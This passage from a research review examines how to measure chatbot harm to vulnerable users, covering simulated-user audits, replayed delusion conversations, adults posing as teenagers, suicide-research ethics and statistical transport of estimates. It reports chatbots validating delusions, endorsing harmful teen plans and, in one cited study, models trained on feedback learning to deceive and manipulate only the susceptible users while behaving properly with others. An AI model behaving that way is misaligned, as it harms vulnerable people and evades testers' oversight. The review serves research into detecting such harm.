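Reverse causation of this kind can produce a strong association by itself. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 are in crisis, and that chatbots have no effect on anyone's mental health. If 30% of the people in crisis use a chatbot heavily, compared with 10% of everyone else, there are 300 heavy users in crisis and 9,900 who aren't. Heavy users are then almost four times as likely to be in crisis as the rest of the population (2.9% compared with 0.8%).

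OpenAI's figures could also miss harm, because they don't show how the same users would have fared without ChatGPT. A chatbot might help many distressed people a little and make a few much worse, while the overall share in crisis hardly changed.

Transcripts sometimes give more direct evidence of what an AI contributed. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study sent messages Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Without Claude, they presumably wouldn't have sent those words. Moore and colleagues describe a person who came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, based on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics. It is much harder to tell whether the Claude users' relationships would have suffered anyway, or whether the person in Moore's study would have developed a different delusion without the chatbot.

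Chat logs and platforms' prevalence figures can show that a harmful outcome occurs and roughly who is at risk, but they can seldom show how much of the harm the AI caused. Researchers can still use the prevalence figures to calculate limits on an estimate, and the chat logs to design tests with simulated users.

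## Can simulated users stand in for the people left out?

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person. It can play someone whom experiments exclude, such as a fifteen-year-old or a person in a psychotic episode, thousands of times without putting anyone at risk. Because the user is simulated, such a test can measure how the chatbot behaves but cannot directly measure how it affects people.

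### How a simulated audit works

The most thorough example so far is SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues describe in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026). They began by writing 30 user profiles. Three psychiatrists on the team described five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment. The team combined each vulnerability with each of six things a user might want from the conversation, such as agreement with a distorted belief, help with a risky plan or a close relationship with the chatbot.

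A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then played each profile in conversation with the chatbot being tested. The team told it to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards an unsafe reply, without directly asking for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. The conversation ended when this model judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten exchanges. The team ran each of the 30 profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

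A third model, Claude Opus 4.5, then read each conversation and scored the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 13 mental-health measures. The main measure was how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was overall.

### What SIM-VAIL found

The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and best with those who had OCD. They also scored worse when users romanticized their condition, sought dependence on the chatbot or wanted help with something risky. Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on. Weilnhammer and colleagues' explanation is that replies which would support most people, such as validation, can reinforce whatever keeps a disorder going.

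To check whether the vulnerabilities mattered, the team also simulated a healthy adult with the same six aims, and the chatbots' behaviour was significantly less concerning. In another test, the researchers replaced the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more with a safer one and let the conversation continue. According to the *Peer Review File*, the chatbot's first reply after the replacement scored 0.68 points lower than in an unedited copy of the conversation, and its fifth scored 0.42 points lower.

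At least 518 of the 810 conversations contained a reply that scored 7 or more. The simulated user was trying to produce such replies, and the team gave all 30 profiles equal weight, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often real patients get them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average score, 1.02 out of 10. GPT-5 came second with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Because Claude models had also played the users and scored the replies, the team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. That is still lower than GPT-5's 3.02, but the comparison is uneven because the other chatbots' scores came from the audit that used Claude in those roles.

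### What the clinicians checked

The team asked 27 doctors to rate 375 exchanges from these conversations. In 80% of their ratings, the simulated user's message was "broadly plausible" or read as genuine, and in 1% it was clearly artificial. The doctors' safety ratings correlated with the automated scores at 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. The automated scores therefore matched a doctor's ratings about as well as another doctor's would have, but the doctors didn't agree much with one another.

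None of the doctors is known to have been a psychiatrist. Nine were family doctors or non-specialists, one was an anaesthetist, and 17 didn't give a specialty. But a psychiatrist on the research team rated a third of the conversations in full, and those ratings agreed well with the automated ones.

The doctors saw one exchange at a time and judged whether a real person might write such a message. Their judgments don't show that real patients would keep responding the same way. Real patients might change the subject, log off in annoyance or come back three weeks later. The researchers describe the simulated users as "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients".

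### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real chat logs rather than simulated users, drawing on the logs of people with delusions described in the previous section. The researchers selected 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, from 18 people's conversations. At each user message, they gave the model being tested the real conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. Another model checked the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then discarded the reply and moved on to the user's next real message.

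SIM-VAIL's invented users can react to the chatbot, whereas a replay uses a real user's messages, which stay the same whatever the tested model says. If the model suggests getting some sleep and calling a doctor, the next message still answers whatever the original chatbot said. The history also makes it seem that the tested model has been encouraging the delusion all along, which it might never have done.

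The table shows how often two kinds of behaviour appeared.

| Replies from | Delusional behaviours | Relationship behaviours, such as expressing romantic interest |
|---|---|---|
| The original conversations | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| Grok 4.20 without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |

GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, yet it did much better when the researchers ran it again. They had deliberately selected harmful stretches of conversation, so a second attempt would tend to look milder even if nothing else had changed. The original chatbots may also have had memories of other conversations or hidden instructions that the replay lacked. GPT-5.4's improvement is therefore better measured from 50.3% than from 86.2%. The improvement is still large, but these rates may be lower than those in ordinary use of the same models.

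Longer conversation histories made some behaviours worse. When the team added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which replies to suicidal thoughts failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An audit that stops after ten exchanges, as SIM-VAIL does, may therefore underestimate the danger to someone who has been talking to the same chatbot for months.

### Adults playing teenagers

Researchers can also play the vulnerable person themselves, as Common Sense Media's testers did with companion chatbots. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers, aged 14 to 16, in conversations with ten therapy, companion and general-purpose chatbots. In each role, Clark asked the chatbot to endorse two bad ideas, praised it for being helpful and pressed it to take a clear position.

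Nine of the ten chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk only to her AI friends. Three supported her wish to join those friends "in eternity", though they may have missed the reference to suicide. Three approved of a 14-year-old dating a 24-year-old teacher, and none approved of a boy with mania trying cocaine. Clark gives the total as 19 endorsements out of 60, but both tables in the paper add up to 20.

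Four of the chatbots required users to confirm that they were adults, then continued the conversation when the user gave a much younger age. An age limit on an app is therefore weak evidence that teenagers aren't using it. But the audit was small, and one person wrote the scenarios, played the teenagers and scored the replies.

Chatbots have changed since then, but newer products have failed similar checks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested it and rated it an "unacceptable risk". The non-profit's head of AI programmes said the teen version behaved much like the previous version, including in whether it acted like the child's friend.

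### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

Simulated users first mattered to this subject as a way to train models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll rewarded language models for replies that got good feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

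Tests on randomly chosen users can miss manipulation that affects only a small group, which is a strong argument for testing chatbots with vulnerable profiles. If a chatbot manipulates only the 2% of users who are susceptible, a tester who tries it with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of them and therefore seeing no manipulation.

Later work has found parts of this pattern outside the laboratory. In Anthropic's data, real users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or values, so the incentive that Williams and Carroll simulated does exist. SIM-VAIL found that commercial chatbots behave worse with users who seem vulnerable, but that result doesn't show that the chatbots had learned to target anyone. A chatbot that agreed warmly with everybody would also score worse with a user who had delusions, because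 it would be agreeing with delusions. Newer models also generally did better than older ones in SIM-VAIL, with Grok as the exception.

### More manipulation, but how much more effect?

All these tests measure what a chatbot does when a user seems vulnerable. They are evidence about propensity, not efficacy, because no vulnerable people took part. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem when a reviewer asked for evidence of changes in the user's behaviour. They replied that their simulated users were hard to interpret because they had been instructed to keep pushing, and that a conclusive answer would need realistic simulators and validated ways of scoring users' behaviour.

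Even measured propensity can differ between simulated and real users, because a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes. Akbulut and colleagues also generated public-policy conversations with simulated participants, and the table compares the results with the rates for real participants.

| The chatbot's instructions | Replies with manipulative tactics, real participants | Replies with manipulative tactics, simulated participants |
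|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a covert goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The rates were more than twice as high with simulated participants as with real ones. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because real and simulated people converse differently. The team could also use harsher prompts when no humans were involved, which may explain part of the gap. The simulated participants varied in how much they knew and how readily they resisted advice, but none had a profile that included depression or loneliness. The comparison therefore doesn't show how large the gap would be for vulnerable users.

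Using manipulative tactics more often doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more influential. In the human data, people changed their minds less often in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources of information. The appeals to fear and guilt didn't necessarily make people harder to persuade, because the chatbot may have used them mainly when participants resisted. Still, the doubled rate of manipulative tactics with simulated participants doesn't mean the chatbot would change twice as many minds.

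In other settings, simulated users make a chatbot's job too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages when playing a customer, while real customers were polite in 15.3% of theirs. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of real customers' messages. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between how real users and 24 simulators behave in coding and writing tasks.

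*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports more encouraging results, finding that simulators with detailed user profiles can be a cheap and effective substitute for people in evaluating AI assistants. That is plausible for ranking assistants on ordinary tasks, but predicting how much a frightened person's beliefs will shift is much harder.

### Do simulated people change their minds like real ones?

A few studies have compared simulated and human persuasion directly. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), chatbots encouraged environmentally friendly attitudes in about 1,200 real Americans, simulated copies of those people, and 1,200 invented people. After a chat that wasn't personalized, support for climate policies rose by about 1.4 points on a 100-point scale among the real participants, about 5 points among their simulated copies, and about 10 points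 among the invented people.

The team chose its four persuasion strategies partly because they had worked best in 15,000 earlier simulations. Among the four, those that left simulated people with the strongest support for climate policies tended to leave real people with the weakest. Four strategies are too few to establish that the rankings reverse, but the result gives no reason to trust simulations to pick the most persuasive strategy.

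Simulations don't always exaggerate in this way. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 British adults for their opinions before and after reading Reddit comments, then had six models play each participant. Five of the six showed no significant overall bias in the final opinions when given a participant's real starting opinion, but all six failed when they had to generate the starting opinion themselves.

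Two of these findings matter particularly for vulnerable people. The models' stated opinions changed more often than real participants' but by smaller amounts, whereas real participants usually kept their opinions and occasionally changed them a lot. A simulation could get the average right while missing the few people who change drastically, who may be the ones most at risk. Adding demographic and personality details also had no consistent effect on accuracy, which matters because audits of vulnerable users rely on a written profile to make the simulated person respond differently. A detailed psychiatric profile might work better, but that needs testing.

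Whether a simulated user is persuaded can depend more on which model plays the user than on the argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change their mind. The study paired 3,016 replies that had changed the poster's mind with 3,016 that had not, and each model played the original poster and decided whether each reply was convincing. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

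By design, half of the replies had changed the real person's mind. The published error rates imply that about 80% of the replies changed the simulated user's mind when the simulator was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and about 33% when it was GLM-4.7. A researcher could therefore make the same arguments look very persuasive or quite weak by switching simulators. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals, which may be a serious flaw in a stand-in for someone lonely or distressed. Their answers matched one another considerably more than they matched those of humans, so checking one simulator against another could make both look more accurate than they are.

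### Why validation is circular

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls a common approach "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a simulation matches human results and then use it in place of people. To validate a simulation of manipulation, researchers would need to measure real people's beliefs or choices before and after talking to the chatbot, with a control group, and have the simulator predict the results without seeing them. It would have to predict the effect's size as well as its direction, and the differences between groups as well as the average. For long-term chatbot use, it would also have to predict how much of the effect remained at the next session.

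Researchers can calibrate a simulator against experiments on ordinary adults, but it is hard to extend the correction to people who weren't in those experiments. Suppose a chatbot shifts real adults without depression by 10 points and simulated ones by 20, so the simulator doubles the effect. The same chatbot shifts simulated adults with depression by 40 points. If the simulator doubles the effect for them too, the true figure is 20. But if it relies on a stereotype of depressed people as helpless, it might exaggerate the effect by a factor of four, and the true figure would be 10, the same as for adults without depression. If it also underestimates the effect of emotional appeals by enough to cancel out the exaggeration, the true figure could be 40.

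The data on adults without depression fit all three possibilities. To choose between them, researchers would need to measure how far the chatbot shifts real people with depression, which is the experiment the simulation was supposed to replace. They could probably run that experiment with adults who have mild or moderate depression. No such measurements exist for children or people in an acute crisis, so a simulator's predictions about them can't be checked.

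Researchers could still partly check a simulator by tuning it on adults with no symptoms of depression or mild ones, having it predict the results for adults with moderate symptoms, and then testing those adults. Success would make its predictions about severe depression somewhat more credible, though people may respond quite differently once they are severely ill.

Chat logs allow a different check, because they contain messages from people who were in crisis. Researchers could compare these with a simulated user's messages and correct the simulator where it is too articulate, too cooperative or too persistent. That would make tests of propensity more realistic. But the logs have no control group, so they can't show how much a chatbot changed anyone's mind. A simulator could therefore write exactly like a person in crisis and still be wrong about how much a chatbot would influence them.

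## Can vulnerable people be studied safely?

Researchers can't check a simulated vulnerable user without measuring real vulnerable people, so they need ways to study these people without hurting them. Psychiatrists have long faced a similar problem with suicidal patients, whom they commonly exclude from trials of new treatments.

### The argument over inclusion

Nugent, Ballard and colleagues (2019) argue in *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* that excluding suicidal patients doesn't keep suicide out of trials. Suicidal thoughts come and go, so someone who passes screening may be suicidal a month later. They cite a pooled analysis of antidepressant trials that recorded 130 suicide attempts and 19 suicides among 19,639 depressed patients. The rates were similar whether patients received the new drug, an older drug or a placebo.

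The same argument applies to AI studies, where health screens also miss some vulnerable people. A team that believes it has screened out everyone at risk has little reason to keep a clinician on call. Admitting vulnerable people openly and monitoring them could be safer than admitting them by accident.

The main argument against inclusion is that someone who wants to die may not care enough about a study's risks to give meaningful consent. Nugent and colleagues reply that psychiatric patients are generally capable of consenting, though they acknowledge that it is unclear from the supporting studies whether any of the patients were suicidal. They also suggest that a lower standard of capacity is acceptable in a trial that might help the patient. This defence is much weaker for a manipulation study, which offers no such help and hides part of its purpose. Even Nugent and colleagues would exclude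 anyone the research might significantly harm, whatever that person wanted.

### Does asking about suicide cause harm?

In a 2015 survey that Nugent and colleagues cite, 65% of ethics committee members worried that suicide research might make participants more suicidal. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) tested this fear by pooling 18 studies that asked people about suicide or showed them related material. The table uses the breakdown in The Mental Elf's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help*.

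| Outcome | Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Before and after | 3,699 | Fell by 0.13 standard deviations |
| Suicidal thoughts | Exposed and unexposed groups | 7,398 | No difference |
| Distress | Exposed and unexposed groups | 3,430 | No increase |
| Suicide attempts | Exposed and unexposed groups | 5,261 | Odds 29% lower in the exposed group |

The fall in suicidal thoughts is weak evidence of a benefit, because people who feel terrible when they join a study often feel better later anyway. Adolescents' suicidal thoughts fell nearly twice as much as adults', but that result is based on 89 adolescents. The comparisons with unexposed groups are more convincing, and they show no sign of harm.

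Two other meta-analyses also found no significant harm from asking people about suicide. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) covered 13 articles, and *What's the harm in asking?* pooled eight studies but called for more randomised trials with a low risk of bias. Young people seem to tolerate the questions too. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* describes a randomised trial in which students who were asked about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than students who weren't. Among high-risk students, those who were asked were less distressed than those who weren't.

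Frequent questions do seem to upset some people, however. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023) asked 82 people with current suicidal thoughts to answer questions four times a day for three weeks. Average mood didn't change, but 22% said afterwards that taking part had worsened their mood, and 18% that it had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe symptoms were more likely to report these reactions. *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* reports interviews with another high-risk group, some of whom said the questions had triggered or intensified suicidal thoughts. The effect faded within hours, and nobody reported that it had led to suicidal behaviour.

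### Why a question is a weaker exposure

Any harm from an interview about suicide is a side effect, and the participant knows what the questions are about and can decline to answer. A manipulative chatbot pushes towards a particular answer, hides that it is doing so and adapts when the person resists. An experiment in harmful manipulation fails if nobody moves towards the harmful option.

Some suicide researchers have used stronger exposures. In *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide*, Huang, Funsch and colleagues (2021) put people in realistic virtual scenes where they could choose a simulated suicide or a safe alternative. In the first study, people with a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts were no more suicidal a month later, but the study had no unexposed comparison group. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 79 low-risk people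 to these scenes and 80 to neutral ones. They found no significant increase in suicidality an average of about two years later.

This is reassuring about vivid material, but 79 people are too few to rule out a rare harm. If the scenes seriously harmed one person in 100, there would be a 45% chance (0.99⁷⁹) of seeing no case, even if everyone returned for the follow-up. The scenes also weren't designed to persuade anyone that suicide was a good idea. The suicide studies therefore support asking vulnerable people hard questions and monitoring them closely, but they don't establish that manipulating them is safe.

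### Rating sample dialogues

Adolescents can judge a chatbot without talking to it. In the rating study by Kim and colleagues, parents consented, then passed a separate link to their child, who agreed to take part and read two short transcripts. The survey took about 15 minutes. Parents also said which chatbot they would prefer for their child, and 29% chose the one that stressed it had no feelings, compared with 14% of the adolescents.

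That disagreement is a problem for an even more cautious design, used in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), in which parents and child-psychology experts judged excerpts from real conversations between young people and AI companions. The study itself didn't expose children to any material, but it measured what adults consider risky. Adults may be alarmed by messages that teenagers would ignore, and may not recognize when a message would strongly appeal to a teenager.

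Rating studies measure preference, trust and perhaps the ability to recognise manipulation. They don't measure the effect of a live conversation, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, or any effect of repeated exposure. A teenager might recognise a guilt trip in someone else's transcript but still give in to one from a favourite AI character.

### Steering towards a good or neutral choice

A chatbot could instead encourage participants to do something that benefits them, such as saving part of a bonus or calling a friend. The nearest example with adolescents is the balloon game described earlier, in which only the cautious avatar changed their behaviour. People's response to good advice may therefore be a poor guide to their response to bad advice. Someone with depression might show the opposite pattern, dismissing encouragement but readily accepting criticism.

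Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by offering participants a choice between two equally good options. If a chatbot steers people towards one of two similar charities, nobody is worse off, and researchers can still measure its influence. But such a choice doesn't show how much people might resist when something important is at stake. Even harmless steering can be manipulative, so participants still need a debriefing.

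### Taking something away from existing users

Researchers can avoid introducing vulnerable people to a risky product by having existing users cut back, as Zhao and colleagues did in the trial described earlier. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and detected messages that participants sent to ChatGPT from other devices. Of the people in the 14-day group who finished the trial, 81% complied fully. They had more social interactions each day than the control group and did not differ significantly from it in time spent working.

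Payments may also have distorted the trial's sample. About 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the group that gave up AI for two weeks. One likely reason is that controls earned a bonus of only $5.71 for complying, while the others earned $80. The trial was also mostly not a study of companionship, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity and a fifth had never used AI socially.

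Reduction trials measure what changes when established users reduce their exposure. They miss people who refuse to cut back and people who already quit because the product harmed them.

### Raising exposure in steps

Drug researchers often begin with a low dose and increase it only if the first participants come to no harm. Kirk and colleagues took a related step by testing their warmer and colder AI on 297 people before the main trials. They tried settings from −1.5 to +1.5 and kept those between −1 and +1, mainly because the model stayed coherent and controllable in that range. The main trials then used all five settings at once, rather than starting low and increasing them. Participants had a "Report Harm" button, which they used only for technical problems. The trial still falls short of a staged safety trial, in which an independent board would approve each step.

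A staged trial could measure the level at which warning signs first appear. Each step would have to last long enough for slow effects to develop, since reliance on the AI was still growing after four weeks. Researchers couldn't assume that more warmth means more risk, because attachment peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1, where the AI may have seemed excessive. A safe result at the highest setting therefore wouldn't show that a milder one was safe. Because the trial would stop at the first signs of trouble, it couldn't measure the worst effects.

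### Product changes and donated histories

Companies change their products without ethics review, and researchers can study what happens next. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 such changes on 19 platforms, including shutdowns, removed features and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025. It compares Reddit posts from before and after the changes, using other communities to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately, and several of these worsened more when the change removed more of what sustained the user's relationship with the AI.

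The average is probably too high for product changes in general, because Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost all access or there was a documented negative reaction to it. Reddit posts also don't show how each person in a community feels. After a 2023 update to the companion app Replika, the share of posts about mental health on its forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). Some of that rise could come from upset users posting more while contented ones stayed silent.

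The Character.AI ban could support a better comparison, between users just under 18, who lost access, and those just over, who kept it. The two groups should otherwise be very similar. Researchers would need the company's records and reliable ages, but they would get rare causal evidence about minors without having to withdraw anyone's access themselves. However, they would be measuring the effect of losing a companion, not its power to persuade.

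Donated chat histories show what the AI said over months or years, but they usually lack a control group. Zhao and colleagues partly combined a randomised trial with data donation by asking participants to share their ChatGPT usage data. Of the 442 people who answered the final follow-up, 326 agreed. Full transcripts from a randomised trial would be more informative, but participants with the most painful conversations may be the least willing to share them.

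### A trial with a less affectionate companion

None of these studies randomly assigned established companion users to a safer version of the same companion. Such a trial might work as follows.

**Participants and consent.** The researchers recruit 1,000 adults through a companion app they have used almost daily for at least six months. Loneliness and depression don't disqualify anyone. A clinician interviews people who report suicidal intent. The researchers turn away those in immediate danger and those who can't explain in their own words what they are agreeing to. In the consent form, the researchers tell participants that the companion may become less affectionate and that some of its suggestions will be part of the study. Participants can switch back at any time and remain in the trial.

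Half the participants keep their current companion. For the other half, the companion gradually becomes less relationship-seeking over two weeks. It stops claiming to have feelings or to miss the user, but keeps its name, its memory and a friendly manner. The warning and the gradual change matter because an experiment that Do and colleagues cite found that advance notice reduced feelings of loss when an AI interaction ended. The new version also shouldn't be cold, because in Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of people felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest AI, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

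**Outcomes.** After 12 weeks, both versions recommend one of two equally good options, such as two similar charities, picked at random by the app and given without a reason. If 65% choose charity A when the companion recommends it and 35% choose it when the companion recommends B, the companion's influence is 30 percentage points. The researchers compare this figure between the two groups, counting people who switched back as members of their original group. With one choice per person, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points either way. A dozen choices per person might reduce it to about 4. Surveys also track loneliness, depression, anxiety and distress at parting from the AI.

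**Monitoring.** Participants answer a few questions about their mood and safety every week. Follow-up could follow the Australian study described in *Understanding suicidal transitions in Australian adults*, in which a clinical psychologist assesses anyone who meets set criteria or asks for a call. Participants shouldn't be removed automatically for reporting a suicidal thought. Nugent and colleagues warn that such a rule can encourage people to hide their thoughts from staff.

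**Stopping rule.** An independent board sees the results for each group and pauses the trial if the difference in their rates of serious deterioration exceeds twice its standard error. With 500 people in each group and 25 cases among those who kept their companion, 41 cases in the other group would trigger a pause. Repeated checks will cause some false alarms, but a needless pause is much less serious than missing real harm. The rule works in both directions, so the board could also find that the existing companion is more dangerous. Any suicide or attempt leads to an immediate review, whatever the totals.

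### Removal is not introduction in reverse

This trial would estimate the effect of making an established companion less affectionate. Many people would instead want to know how an affectionate companion affects someone who starts using one. The invented figures below show how much the two effects can differ.

| | Never had a warm companion | After six months with one | Six months with one, then 12 weeks with a less warm version | Effect of introduction | Effect of removal |
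|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on choices (points) | 10 | 30 | 25 | +20 | −5 |
| Loneliness score | 40 | 45 | 48 | +5 | +3 |

In the first row, most of the companion's influence remains after the change, perhaps because the user already trusts it. Reversing the sign of the removal effect would suggest that introducing a warm companion adds 5 points of influence, when it actually adds 20. In the second row, the companion makes people lonelier, and so does losing its affection. The same reversal would suggest that warm companions reduce loneliness.

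Zhao and colleagues' results are weak evidence of this asymmetry. Two weeks after the trial, when everyone was free to use AI again, the group that had given it up for 14 days was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group. If introducing AI and removing it had equal and opposite effects, a return to normal use should have erased the benefit. But that group also reported using AI less than the control group did, and the usage data were too noisy to show whether it had.

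To estimate the effect of introduction, a company could randomly assign new users to a warmer or less warm version when they sign up. The study wouldn't bring anyone new to the app, because these users would have chosen to start using it anyway. In the Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano, by contrast, the participants hadn't sought out a companion.

### What remains off limits

No safeguard makes it acceptable to deliberately steer a child or a person in crisis towards something harmful. *Research with adolescents who engage in non-suicidal self-injury* says that briefly lowering a participant's mood may be acceptable if researchers can restore it and the benefits outweigh the risks. A sad film clip could meet those conditions, but a chatbot that convinces a suicidal man that his family would be better off without him could not, because nobody can promise to undo the belief before he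 acts on it. Neither parental permission nor starting with a small dose solves this problem.

Some vulnerable people could probably take part safely in low-stakes studies. An adult with moderate depression could play an investment game with imaginary money, for example, or a fifteen-year-old could let a chatbot influence a choice between two charities. But if a monitor sees that a companion chatbot that a participant already uses is pushing them towards suicide, the team is ethically required to intervene, even if that person is in the control group. A well-run trial will therefore have little data on the most severe harms.

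## When can an estimate be corrected?

Even the safest trial leaves out some people and some lengths of use, so researchers who want an estimate for all users have to calculate part of it. Epidemiologists call this transporting an estimate, which means using study data to infer the effect in a different population. It works well when a study included every kind of person but in the wrong proportions. When some kinds of people are missing altogether, researchers have to make assumptions that they can't test with the study's data.

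### The calculation

Suppose a chatbot shifts people with low loneliness by 5 points and moderately lonely people by 8, compared with a control group. If 80% of a study's participants have low loneliness and 20% are moderately lonely, the average effect in the study is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6 points. But if the chatbot's actual users are split evenly between the two groups, the average effect on them is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5 points.

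In general,

target effect = Σ (effect in each type of person × that type's share of the target population).

The effects come from the experiment, but researchers can estimate what share of a chatbot's users are lonely by surveying them, without trying to manipulate any of them.

Weighting the participants gives the same answer. Each person's weight is their type's share of the target population divided by its share of the study. This is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for people with low loneliness and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for moderately lonely people. Weights are more convenient when a type depends on many characteristics, such as age, depression and daily use, because a statistical model can estimate how likely each kind of person was to take part.

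The corrected estimate also depends on whether it is an average over users or over conversations. Suppose moderately lonely users make up half of all users and each have three times as many conversations as the others. They then have three-quarters of the conversations, and the average effect per conversation is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 8 = 7.25 points, if someone's hundredth conversation affects them as much as their first.

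### Do people of the same type respond alike?

The calculation gives the right answer if researchers have measured the relevant effect modifiers, people of the same type respond alike inside and outside the study, and every type in the target population also appears in the study (overlap).

Measuring loneliness isn't enough if another characteristic also changes the effect. Suppose that moderately lonely people who confide in chatbots shift by 12 points and those who don't shift by 7. If 20% of the moderately lonely participants confide in chatbots, their average is 8, as before. If 60% of the moderately lonely users do, their average is 10. The true target effect is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 points, but weighting by loneliness alone still gives 6.5.

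Researchers can rarely check this, because they would need to run the experiment in the target population too. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) were able to check it in *Beyond Reweighting* because two large replication projects had repeated the same psychology experiments in laboratories around the world, producing 680 studies at 65 sites. They used the result at one site to predict the result at another, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. Even after this adjustment, the true results fell outside the prediction intervals too often. The paper also cites an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

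Jin and colleagues also found that, on a standardised scale, the unexplained differences between sites were often smaller than the measured differences in who took part. Researchers could therefore use the measured differences to judge how much extra uncertainty to allow for. But Jin and colleagues limit this finding to studies that try to follow the same procedure and differ for many small, accidental reasons. They warn that it may not hold when recruitment changes, for instance from students to middle-aged people. A health screen deliberately changes who takes part, so the finding probably doesn't extend to the people it removes.

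Some existing data would allow a partial correction. Kirk and colleagues could use their questionnaires on loneliness, depression and anxiety to estimate effects for different types of people, then reweight those estimates to match, say, the adult users of a companion app. But people who volunteer for paid studies might still respond differently from equally lonely people who don't.

### A few people or none

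Suppose 40% of the target population has low loneliness, 40% is moderately lonely and 20% is severely lonely. A study of 1,000 people includes 790, 200 and 10 from these groups, respectively. Each severely lonely participant gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20.

Five of these ten people talk to the chatbot and five are controls. If one of the five chatbot users had shifted by 50 points more, the estimate for severely lonely people would be 10 points higher, and the estimate for the whole target population would be 2 points higher. The same change in a participant with low loneliness would raise the population estimate by only 0.05 points. Weighting still works here, but a few people largely determine the result. By a standard approximation, the weighted study is only as precise as an unweighted study of about 200 people.

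Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, show that the uncertainty in a corrected estimate grows without limit as a group's chance of taking part approaches zero. They suggest separating people whom a study represents badly from those whom it doesn't represent at all. Their example is a trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, methadone and buprenorphine, whose results they extended to 166,270 people in a national database. About 2% of these people were under 18 or pregnant, so the trial's rules excluded them. Another 8% would have needed extreme weights. For the remaining 90%, methadone raised the share of people who completed treatment by an estimated 24.9 percentage points. Lu and Basu chose the 90% cut-off, and they acknowledge that a good one is hard to find.

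A third of the badly represented group were black people aged 55 to 64 who neither injected drugs nor depended on other drugs. The trial did include black people and people of that age, but hardly anyone with all of these characteristics. A manipulation study could have the same problem if it included plenty of lonely people and heavy chatbot users, but hardly anyone who was both.

If a health screen removes all ten severely lonely people from the study, their weight becomes 0.20/0, which is undefined. A larger weight can't solve the problem, because there is no one to give it to. If *x* is the effect on severely lonely people, the target effect is

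0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2*x* = 5.2 + 0.2*x*.

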